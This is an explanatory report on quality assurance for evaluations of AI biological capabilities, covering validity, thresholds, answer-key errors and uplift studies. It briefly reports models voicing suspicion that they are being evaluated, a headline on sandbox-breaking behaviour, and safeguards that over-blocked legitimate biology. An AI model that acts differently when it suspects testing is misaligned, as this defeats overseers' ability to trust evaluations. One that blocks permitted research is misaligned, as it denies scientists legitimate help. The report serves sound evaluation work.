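# Quality assurance for evaluations of AI capabilities in the life sciences

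## How a biological capability evaluation works and where errors enter

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do on specified tasks. In the life sciences, those tasks range from diagnosing a failed experiment from a written description to writing the code that drives a laboratory robot. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which take in and produce text, or agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. A few are specialised biological models that predict or design protein and DNA sequences. Quality assurance checks whether the resulting score can be trusted.

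A score measures a model's ability, which is only one part of risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, convenes a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group's founding overview, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, states that no biological capability evaluation measures biological risk directly. Inferring risk from a score requires a threat model, which is an explicit account of who might misuse a capability, by what route and with what resources. It also requires evidence that the tested ability would remove an obstacle on that route. A model may score highly on virology questions while its user still lacks materials, a laboratory and practical skills.

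### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers test their own models before release and publish the results in a model report, or system card. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model had reached the company's CB-1 level, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It therefore released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on two earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) similarly has one set of biological evaluations for the company's High level and another for its Critical level. Outsiders cannot always tell how a company reaches its decision from the results. When Anthropic decided that a later model, Mythos 5.2, also fell short of CB-2, the blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what higher number would have changed the decision.

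Independent assessors do a second round of testing, often with little time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to OpenAI's model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that one early variant, running without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, refused only 2.1% of requests on a high-risk benchmark. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new variant that refused every request.

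Governments have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute was among the outside bodies that examined Mythos 5.2 before its release. Academic groups build many of the benchmarks and run studies with human participants. No single binding standard governs all this work, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

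These decisions affect working scientists as well as would-be attackers. Anthropic offers one model in two forms, Fable 5.2, which blocks most biology research tasks, and Mythos 5.2, which organisations can apply to use through a life sciences verification programme. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users for access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Some evaluations measure usefulness for its own sake, such as OpenAI's Bio-Probe, mentioned in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The model reads a hypothesis and the context of an experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI scores the estimates against 21 unpublished results from seven academics to explore whether a model could help researchers choose what to test next.

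### The types of evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, sorts biological evaluations by method (benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies) and by domain (scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of biological processes). The Forum's more general brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, sorts evaluations by purpose. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. A safeguard evaluation tests what users can still get from the model once safeguards are in place, and an uplift study measures how much the system changes what people can do. In practice, most evaluations use one of five designs.

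Question benchmarks put a fixed set of questions to a model and count the correct answers. They are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory problems, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio's Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that this format covers only a single exchange, whereas real help usually takes many.

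The Forum's scheme counts agentic tasks as benchmarks, but these tasks require the system to produce working output. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that included writing code for liquid-handling robots. Every agent beat the median expert on all three, though the agents did less well where a task called for new bioinformatics reasoning than where published protocols could guide them.

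In a red-team exercise, people, usually experts, act as attackers and change their approach as the model responds. This is a good way to discover problems nobody had listed in advance, but the results are a poor basis for comparing two models because each conversation goes differently.

Safeguard tests measure what a system declines to do. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 prompts in three tiers. These range from hazardous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, to ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about. The test scores a model both for refusing the hazardous prompts and for answering the benign ones. A refusal is not evidence that a model lacks the information, because the model may well be withholding it. A refusal also reveals little about the model's other outputs. The review *Artificial intelligence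 and biosecurity* (2026) reports that, on the SPIKE-Bench benchmark, refusals poorly predicted the risk scores of the protein sequences that language models generated.

Uplift studies compare people who have AI access with people who do not. In 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices either language models or the internet alone, and set them eight weeks of hands-on laboratory tasks. Overall success did not differ significantly between the two groups. The control group matters because participants' own impressions of how much the model helped can mislead. In an exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but graders never rated any team's report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

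### One evaluation from claim to report

An invented test illustrates where errors can enter. It has 200 open-answer questions on routine laboratory troubleshooting, and a grader marks each answer pass or fail. A group of experts passed 100 of the questions, so before testing the model, the team set a threshold of 50%, below which it will treat the capability as absent. The model passes 110 questions, or 55%, so the team cannot rule the capability out. If the grader had failed eleven of those answers instead, the model would have scored 99 and the team would have treated the capability as absent.

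The evaluation begins with a claim about a capability, in this example that the model can troubleshoot routine laboratory problems about as well as an expert. The typical error is to claim more than the test can show. Two hundred written questions cannot show that a model could run a laboratory. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, asks evaluators to define what they measure before they start and to state what they leave out. For example, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that its biological tests cover two broad domains, knowledge and experimental design, and miss other abilities that could matter in real use.

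Next the team writes the individual questions, called items, and an answer key. Errors in the key can distort scores unnoticed. For example, a question might ask why a routine DNA-copying reaction gave no product, and the key might list only one cause when a good biologist would accept either of two. A model that gives the other cause then loses a mark for a correct answer.

The team must also choose the model version, prompt, tools and reasoning effort. Evaluators call the attempt to bring out the system's best performance elicitation, and the usual mistake is to do too little of it. NTI gives the example of running a model at "high" reasoning effort when "max" was available. The setting can change the score, and evaluators do not always report it.

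The team then starts the runs, each a complete pass through the 200 questions. It may be testing a slightly different model than it thinks, because a company that hosts a model may store its weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or reduce the amount of text it can take in at once. The International Network warns that an overall score can hide this degradation, and suggests comparing early results with the developer's published ones.

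A grading criterion can sound reasonable and still produce wrong grades. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the records of the Active Site trial. At one step, participants had to pick the right DNA fragments from a supplied collection. Under the original coding, 56 people in the AI group counted as successful, but many of them had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues then checked the notebooks for what people had used in their last attempt, and found that only 29 had both the right fragments and a suitable method.

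At the statistical stage, it is a mistake to treat the 55% score as exact. The 200 questions represent a much larger set of similar questions the team could have written. If they are a fair sample of that set, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%, which includes the threshold. NIST has published a statistical method for estimating accuracy over the larger set and tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks.

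Comparing a model's score with experts' scores is misleading if the expert baseline is unfair. If the experts were rushed, or answered questions outside their specialities, their 100 passes understate what experts can do. Under decent conditions they might have passed 120, and a model with 110 would no longer appear to match them.

The last step is the report, where a missing detail can change the meaning of a correct number. If 20 of the model's 90 failures were refusals, excluding them would raise the score from 55% (110 out of 200) to 61% (110 out of 180). Either figure is defensible if the reader knows which one it is. SecureBio publishes scores that exclude refusals and labels them as such. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, to see which details they include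 or omit.

### Validity, reliability, repeatability and reproducibility

Validity is whether a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Construct validity is narrower: whether the test measures the capability it is meant to measure. If the questions in the invented test came from popular troubleshooting guides, 110 passes might measure how well the model remembers the guides. External validity is whether the result carries over to real conditions, such as when a user describes the problem badly and forgets to mention the temperature.

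A test is more reliable the less its score changes across repeated runs, different graders or equivalent sets of questions. If a second panel grades the same 200 answers and passes only 96, the test has a reliability problem, which in this case reverses the conclusion.

Repeatability is agreement between runs by the same team with the same setup. Scores of 110, 109 and 111 would show good repeatability. Perfect agreement is too much to expect, because the International Network notes that a model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, depending on how the provider batches requests. Reproducibility is agreement when another team, or the same team with a rebuilt setup, repeats the evaluation. If a second laboratory follows the published description and gets 97, it has failed to reproduce the result, and an undisclosed setting is a likely cause.

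None of the last three guarantees validity. A test could return 110 every time, in every laboratory, and still be invalid because it measures memory for troubleshooting guides instead of the intended ability.

### False reassurance and false alarm

Errors can raise or lower the score. A weak prompt, a degraded copy of the model or a harsh grader lowers it, and may falsely reassure a team that a capability is absent. According to NTI, a low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators elicited the system's abilities adequately. A newer concern is that models may suspect they are being evaluated. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which the company says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

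A model looks more capable than it is when the grader is lenient, the expert baseline is weak, or the training data contains test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. These false alarms also do harm, because developers respond to alarming scores with restrictions that block legitimate biologists. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 made about 40% fewer biology blocks in early testing than its predecessor, with safeguards that it calls equally robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks added no protection.

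Opposite errors can also cancel. If the model passes 15 questions only because they were in its training data, and the grader wrongly fails 15 good answers, the total is still 110. Even a correct total therefore doesn't prove that the test is sound, so each stage needs its own check.

### Why biology is harder to test than mathematics or code

Answers to biology questions are seldom as easy to check as a formal proof, which a computer can verify, or a piece of code, which a programmer can run. For example, the reason cells in a dish are growing slowly depends on the cell type, the growth medium, the incubator and recent handling, and two competent biologists may reasonably give different answers. Question writers can add context to narrow the answers down, but each added detail makes the question less like the vague ones people really ask.

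Much of the expertise is tacit, meaning that people acquire it at the bench and struggle to write it down. How much this matters is disputed. In the Active Site trial, only 12 people in the AI group completed the step that began with choosing DNA fragments. Supposedly, 56 had chosen the right fragments, which would mean that 21% of them succeeded at the hands-on part and would suggest that poor bench skills were the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 29 who had chosen correctly, which raises the success rate to 41% and suggests that bad advice from the models explains more of the failures. They acknowledge that their recount cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows how the people with the wrong fragments would have done with the right ones.

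Often only a laboratory test can confirm that an answer is right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance at the bench, and that evaluators have often not shown that it does. Cai reports that SecureBio has tested in the laboratory some of the protocols that AI agents wrote for ABC-Bench. This is the right kind of check, but it is slow and expensive, which helps explain why a test like Bio-Probe rests on only 21 results. Answers from specialised biological models are even harder to check, because when a model proposes a protein that has never existed, there is no answer key.

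Finally, the most sensitive evaluations are the hardest for outsiders to check, because evaluators cannot publish everything. The questions themselves may point towards misuse, and Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that even a report on such tests can draw attention to dangerous possibilities.

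## Defining the capability and showing that the test measures it

Suppose a research institute commissions the invented troubleshooting test. Its junior staff ask senior colleagues about failed experiments, and the institute wants to know whether a model could answer their questions instead. To get from that need to a decision, the institute must make four inferences: from the need to a capability, from the capability to a set of tasks, from the answers to a score, and from the score to a conclusion. A safety evaluation starts from a threat model instead of a research need, but the remaining steps are the same.

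To go from a need to the capability that would meet it, evaluators need evidence that troubleshooting skill is what people lack. If experiments at the institute stall mostly because supplies arrive late, better troubleshooting will help little. For misuse, NTI considers that skill at troubleshooting or using scientific tools may be stronger evidence of risk than high scores on knowledge tests, if that skill lets someone complete a step they otherwise couldn't.

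Evaluators must show that their tasks represent the capability they want to measure. They often can't set the real task, so they use a proxy, a safer or simpler task that stands in for it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an extreme example. Evaluators can't directly test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI help, but they can test whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam. Because these achievements are very different, evaluators have to justify treating exam results as evidence of the ability to build a weapon.

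The score depends on a correct answer key, consistent grading and a properly configured system. To draw a conclusion from it, the team also needs evidence that higher scores are associated with better results in practice.

Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that an argument can fail even when each of these inferences is sound. The institute might have a good benchmark score for a bare model, and a good study in which technicians elsewhere fixed more experiments with a chatbot. The two don't combine into one argument, because the study involved a different system, different questions and a different measure of success. Reynolds suggests comparing such studies on five points: the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Where they differ, someone has to show that the difference doesn't matter. In a real case, vendors advertised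 their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

An average can also hide large differences between topics. The model's 110 passes might consist of 90 out of 100 questions on copying DNA and 20 out of 100 on growing cells. The overall score of 55% would then badly mislead an institute that mostly grows cells, so evaluators should publish the score for each topic.

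### Content, criterion and construct validity

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies to AI a scheme that psychologists developed for validating tests of people. It sorts the evidence into content validity, criterion validity, and a narrower kind of construct evidence that comes from comparing tests with one another.

A test has content validity if it covers the whole capability, not only the part that is easy to measure. If 180 of the 200 questions concern DNA copying because those were quick to write, the test covers too little of laboratory troubleshooting. Specialists can check coverage by listing the kinds of failure that laboratories meet and counting the questions on each. *Position* (2025), which treats AI evaluation as a problem of social science measurement, notes that anyone can examine content validity but that relevant experts often do it best. If the evaluators publish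 the list and the counts, outsiders can judge the coverage even when the questions stay secret.

Leaving realistic context out of a test can matter as much as leaving out topics. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on choosing specialised biological software. Many scored around 80% when a question described a function, such as designing a protein. All of them did worse when the choice came inside a realistic research scenario. Refusals don't explain the whole drop, because it also appeared in models that answered nearly every question. The team then had agents operate two of the tools on several proteins, including green fluorescent protein, a harmless glowing protein that biologists use as a marker. Most agents could not do this reliably, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes in working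 on their own. A test made up only of plain questions would have missed both the drop in scores and the agents' trouble operating the tools.

A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside measure of the same ability. The institute could deliberately spoil some routine experiments, for example by leaving out an enzyme, and have technicians follow the advice of ten models. If technicians rescue more experiments with advice from the higher-scoring models, the test has concurrent validity. It has predictive validity if the scores predict later results, such as how much time the models save staff over the next year.

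For the third kind of evidence, evaluators compare the test with other tests. A troubleshooting score should rise and fall with other troubleshooting scores (convergent evidence) and correlate much less with scores for unrelated abilities (discriminant evidence). This doesn't always happen. In a comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a 2024 forum post about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, the creator of the laboratory protocol benchmark BioLP-bench reported that GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17% and 7.1% on it. On ProtocolQA, which is supposed to test something similar, they scored 53% and 48%. The models look nearly equal on ProtocolQA, but GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude on BioLP-bench. Results from two models can't show which test is at fault, but they are a good reason to investigate.

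Sometimes a score reflects something irrelevant to the capability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length. In the troubleshooting test, for example, a model that lists fifteen possible causes will often include the right one. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, specialised biological models can solve some sequence benchmarks using only simple features, such as the length of a DNA sequence or the proportions of its four letters. Evaluators can check for this by writing a trivial program that uses only those features. If the program scores nearly as well as the model, the benchmark is a poor measure of the model's grasp of biology.

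Two papers propose more ambitious methods. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that evaluators need a theory of how a capability relates to other capabilities and to things they can observe. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network. A theory of troubleshooting might predict that telling a model the incubator temperature helps it diagnose heat damage but not contamination, and evaluators could then test that prediction. The paper notes that such networks are hard to build for complex abilities like reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses statistics to estimate underlying capabilities from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks. Its method predicted performance on unfamiliar subtasks better than an existing technique did, but the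 subtasks came from a general reasoning benchmark, not laboratory work.

### How often benchmark authors show validity

Most published benchmarks come with much less evidence than this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then checked these by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

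For every article, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into categories, and the first checked the sorting. To test consistency, the team reviewed 46 articles twice. Agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

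About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from readily available data, and another 27% took some of their questions from such data. About 53% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

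Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the capability precisely and say what the definition excludes.
- Separate the capability from other skills that affect the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
- Acknowledge the drawbacks of reusing old questions.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
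- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the capability.

Error analysis is probably the easiest of these for the institute. If biologists read the model's 90 failed answers and find that 30 had the right diagnosis in the wrong format, the test is partly measuring formatting. Bean and colleagues also suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped, which would give outsiders something specific to check. Their review covers conference papers, so it may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review or that biologists publish in specialist venues.

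### ABC-Bench, a test with laboratory confirmation

ABC-Bench, a set of agentic biology tasks from Liu and colleagues, is a useful case because its designers stated their principles and tested one task in the laboratory. They want biosecurity benchmarks to measure dual-use capabilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses) without revealing dangerous information. They also want benchmarks to test AI systems as agents with tools, cover a range of abilities, and follow the steps of a possible route to harm. Scoring should be objective and reproducible, testing should be fast enough to keep up with new models, and the human baseline should be precisely specified.

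The benchmark has three tasks. In Fragment Design, an agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier can make and that will join into a longer sequence. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code that makes a robot join DNA pieces by a standard method. The paper withholds the prompt for the third task, Screening Evasion, which is dual-use. Programs check the agent's output against set criteria and give partial credit.

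The finding that every model beat the median expert does not cover Screening Evasion for three of the eight models, which refused it completely and so have no score on it. A fourth refused it more than 90% of the time. The comparison with experts also has a construct validity problem, because it partly measures coding. The experts had to write code for jobs they would normally do with design software or by hand, and some lost marks through programming errors.

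For the laboratory check, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a real robot. A human assistant told the model where the materials were, supplied photographs of the equipment and passed back any error messages until the script ran. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments, which the team confirmed by sequencing the product. This is direct evidence that the model's code works in the laboratory. It doesn't establish that models with higher benchmark scores succeed more often there, because the team tried only one model. The conditions were also more forgiving than in the benchmark, where the model had to decide for itself whether to check its work. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation.

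### When a low score rules out a capability

Developers often use tests to argue that a capability is absent. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies an unstated assumption that a model is unlikely to have dangerous capabilities if evaluators can't get it to do well on proxy tasks. This assumption is reasonable only if the test is sensitive, meaning that a model with the capability would usually pass it.

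A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability when capable models often score low too. Suppose the evaluators think a model is equally likely to have the capability or lack it, and that a model without it would always score below the threshold. If a capable model would score that low only 5% of the time, a low score reduces the probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 1.05). If vague questions or poor settings would make a capable model score that low half the time, a low score reduces the probability only to about 33% (0.5 ÷ 1.5).

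Biologists check that a test can detect what it is meant to detect by using a positive control, a sample that they know should give a positive result. Evaluators can do the same by giving their test to people or systems that have already shown the ability in practice. If those people or systems fail, the test isn't sensitive enough.

The level of ability also matters. A model that scored 40% on the invented test would probably fall short of expert troubleshooting, but it might still greatly help a beginner who would have scored 10%.

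Even a good test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats capability test results this way. Better elicitation may always reveal more. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, raises this concern about a test in which Anthropic's model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. The model had a budget of one million tokens (the units of text it processes), and the reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times more resources. The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the CB-2 level for novel weapons.

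### Setting thresholds before the run

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes thresholds as predefined points at which a developer should take further action. The invented test's 50% is a rule-out threshold, a score below which the team will treat the capability as absent. A rule-in threshold is a result above which the team will treat it as present. The two usually call for different tests. A rule-out test should be easier than the real task, so that failing it is evidence that the model lacks the capability, while a rule-in test should be realistic and at least as hard as the real task. The institute might use its written questions to rule the capability out, and rule it in only if technicians who follow the model's advice rescue eight out of ten spoiled experiments. If a model scores 55% on the questions and hasn't yet been tested on the experiments,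 the capability is neither ruled out nor ruled in.

Developers have had to make decisions in that grey area. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons, although it had not shown that the model could do so. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes additional levels between the main thresholds, so that outsiders can follow such decisions. In its paper, Google DeepMind likewise prefers tests that track gradual improvement to tests with a single pass mark.

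Whatever the thresholds are, the team should set them before the run. Otherwise, a team that hoped to rule the capability out could look at the 55% and decide that 60% was a more sensible threshold. It could also discard 21 of the questions the model had passed as ambiguous, which would lower the score to 89 out of 179, just under 50%. Some questions may really be ambiguous, but the team should identify them without knowing how the model answered.

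Pre-registration guards against this. Before the run, the team deposits a dated plan where any later change would be noticed. The plan records the claim under test, the versions of the test and the model, the settings and the number of runs. It also gives the rules for marking answers, excluding questions and counting refusals, the thresholds, and the decision that will follow if a result falls above or below them. If the plan is sensitive, the team can show it to a trusted reviewer and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The team can still depart from the plan if it dates and explains each change. Pre-registration is standard in clinical research, and *BioTIER* (2026) describes Active Site's hands-on trial of novices as pre-registered.

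### Epoch AI's analysis of eight developers

In June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI examined the biological evaluations of eight AI developers (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It found no published information on whether four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, ran such evaluations. Automatically graded question benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most of the public benchmarks, but it was unclear what those scores implied. In ProtocolQA, for example, a model has to spot errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, whereas a real user could look up the correct protocol.

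Other tests were hard to interpret because the developers gave few details. In one study, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold at five times that score. That would seem to require a score of 125%, and Anthropic's report didn't say whether scores could go above 100%. Ho and Berg also found that the evaluations largely didn't cover manual skill and access to a laboratory, the two obstacles that sceptics most often cite. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible.

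Some of this is now out of date. Active Site has run its laboratory trial, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness to novices. Of the three most common public benchmarks, Ho and Berg considered only the Virology Capabilities Test still unsaturated, and GPT-6.2 Astra now scores almost three times the expert baseline on it. More organisations now publish results. A month after Epoch's analysis, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) announced that it could not rule out an intermediate level of biological and chemical risk for most of the models it had tested.

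Comparisons between companies' models, which Ho and Berg found to be rare, have begun to appear in developers' own reports. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study in which novices planned a hazardous virology task using either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 on the marking scheme and the Beam group 0.4. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment. Such a comparison can suggest that a new model adds little to what people can already get, but it can't show that what is already available is safe. Reflection acknowledges that its study left out laboratory skill, access to materials and whether the plans would work. Its own laboratory trials are at an early stage, so its report doesn't yet fill the gap that Ho and Berg considered most important.

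### Whether easy proxies are still useful

Ho and Berg regard low scores on written proxies as good evidence that a model adds little risk. A model that can't recognise why a simple reaction failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through fixing it, so an easy proxy could rule out a capability, although it could never confirm one. Ho and Berg call high scores "highly ambiguous", and partly agree with sceptics who object that written proxies are weak evidence of real risk because much of the difficulty lies in manual work and physical resources.

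*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* sets two conditions for this argument. The test must be clearly easier than the real task, and the model must clearly fail it. The post applies these conditions to three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI cited in 2024 when it concluded that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices with laboratory work. None of the tests clearly met both conditions. ProtocolQA was easy enough to meet the first, but the model scored 81%, while experts with internet access had scored about 79%. On a test of obscure practical knowledge, the model scored about 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. On Cloning Scenarios, a set of puzzles about copying and combining DNA, it scored 39% against the experts' 60%. This was the only clear shortfall, but the puzzles may be harder than the work a novice needs help with, so a model could fail them and still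 be useful.

The reply's logic is sound, but today's models pass most of the easy tests, so those tests can no longer rule out that a model could help novices. Proxies may still be useful at higher thresholds, because a task can be hard for a beginner but easy compared with the expert work that Anthropic's CB-2 level concerns. If a model fails such a task despite enough elicitation, that could be real evidence that it cannot do the expert work. For Mythos 5.1, however, the outside reviewers found that Anthropic relied mostly on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and had disclosed no independent check.

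Better evidence of whether AI helps novices now has to come from laboratory studies, and Ho and Berg warn that even these can mislead. A study that provides a well-equipped laboratory may overstate how much AI would help someone who has to build their own, while a study that lasts only a few weeks may understate what a determined person could achieve in a year.

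## Validating the questions and answer keys

A test can cover the right capability and still mark correct answers wrong. The person who writes a question and its answer key may misremember a temperature or copy from a protocol that the manufacturer has since changed. Someone else has to catch such mistakes before anyone relies on the score.

### From first draft to errata

The checks start with choosing writers, and evaluators should ask candidates which procedures they have carried out themselves. Someone with a biology doctorate who has spent ten years sequencing plant DNA is poorly qualified to write about insect cell cultures. With each question, the writer submits an answer, the reasoning behind it and a source that others can look up. If the question relies on bench knowledge that has no published source, the evaluators need a second person with the same experience to check the answer.

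A second specialist should solve the question before seeing the key. This works better than asking whether the key looks right, because a neat explanation can persuade a reviewer who would have reached a different answer alone. If the two answers differ, the writer and the solver compare their reasons, and a third specialist decides if they still disagree. Agreement is good evidence that the key is right but doesn't prove it, since both people may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

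A reviewer then checks whether the wording is clear and whether a competent biologist could defend another answer. The reviewer keeps the question, rejects it or sends it back for revision. A revised question needs a new solver, because the first one now knows the key. Next, the evaluators pilot the remaining questions on a few people and some older models, which often exposes problems that the earlier checks missed. They then freeze the wording, give the test a version number and start using it. Some errors will still turn up, so they keep a dated list of corrections (errata) and recalculate every affected score.

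An outsider can't tell from the finished questions whether any of this validation happened. The records below would help, and a trusted reviewer could inspect them even if the questions stay secret.

| Step | What can go wrong | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing writers | The writer has the degree but has never done the procedure | Each writer's bench experience, by topic |
| Sourcing | The source is out of date or doesn't support the answer | Source, edition and page for each answer |
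| Independent solving | The solver has already seen the key | The solver's answer, time-stamped before first access to the key |
| Review | The reviewer checks the wording and takes the science on trust | Comments and time spent on each question |
| Revision or exclusion | A rewritten question skips the second check | Old and new wording, with the reason for the change |
| Pilot | Too few people or models take part to expose an odd question | Results for every question |
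| Release | Two teams use different versions under one name | Version number and a hash of the file |
| Errata | Someone corrects the key but leaves the old scores standing | Dated corrections and recalculated scores |

Evaluations of specialised biological models need a different second check. If a model predicts how brightly a fluorescent protein glows, the answer key consists of laboratory measurements, which an independent solver cannot work out by reasoning. Repeated measurements of the same protein serve as the check instead, and show how much of the model's apparent error comes from noise in the key.

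### Copying errors in MMLU

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that was a standard measure of language models for several years. Students collected its questions from free online sources and left little documentation of the process. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each subject, and 14 experts examined all 5,700. The experts checked, in order, whether the question and its answer options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the key gave that option. They checked against the original source where they could find it. The team calls the resulting set MMLU-Redux.

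Virology had the highest error rate, at 57% of the questions analysed. The key was wrong in 30% or 33% of the questions (the paper gives both figures), about 15% were unclear, and 4% had more than one correct answer. Many of the wrong keys were for easy questions, such as one that asked for the description of a pandemic. Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when someone extracted the questions from a textbook. If so, the remedy would have been to compare the finished file with the textbook rather than to find better-qualified question writers.

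An estimated 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. The raw rate in the sample was above 9%, but the sample took 100 questions from every subject, which gives small subjects too much weight. Neither average shows the error rate for the virology questions, so a biologist who uses part of a general benchmark needs the rate for that part.

The errors made models look much worse at virology than they were. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all 100 virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the 43 sound ones. The ranking also changed, with one version of Llama 3.1 rising from 16th place to joint first. The change in ranking is less certain than the rise in scores, because one answer out of 43 is worth about two percentage points, and every model's score rose by much more than that.

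Gema and colleagues also tested whether models could find the faulty questions automatically. Claude 3 Opus, given relevant passages from a search index, caught 84% of them but wrongly flagged many others. Newer models may well do better, but an expert should still check what they flag, because if a model can rewrite the key on its own, the test starts to measure agreement with that model.

### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

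Careless copying caused the errors in MMLU's answer keys, but a test written by specialists can have a high error rate for a different reason. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or holders of graduate degrees. Contributors supplied a full explanation of each answer, and a question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped the contributors improve it. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions.

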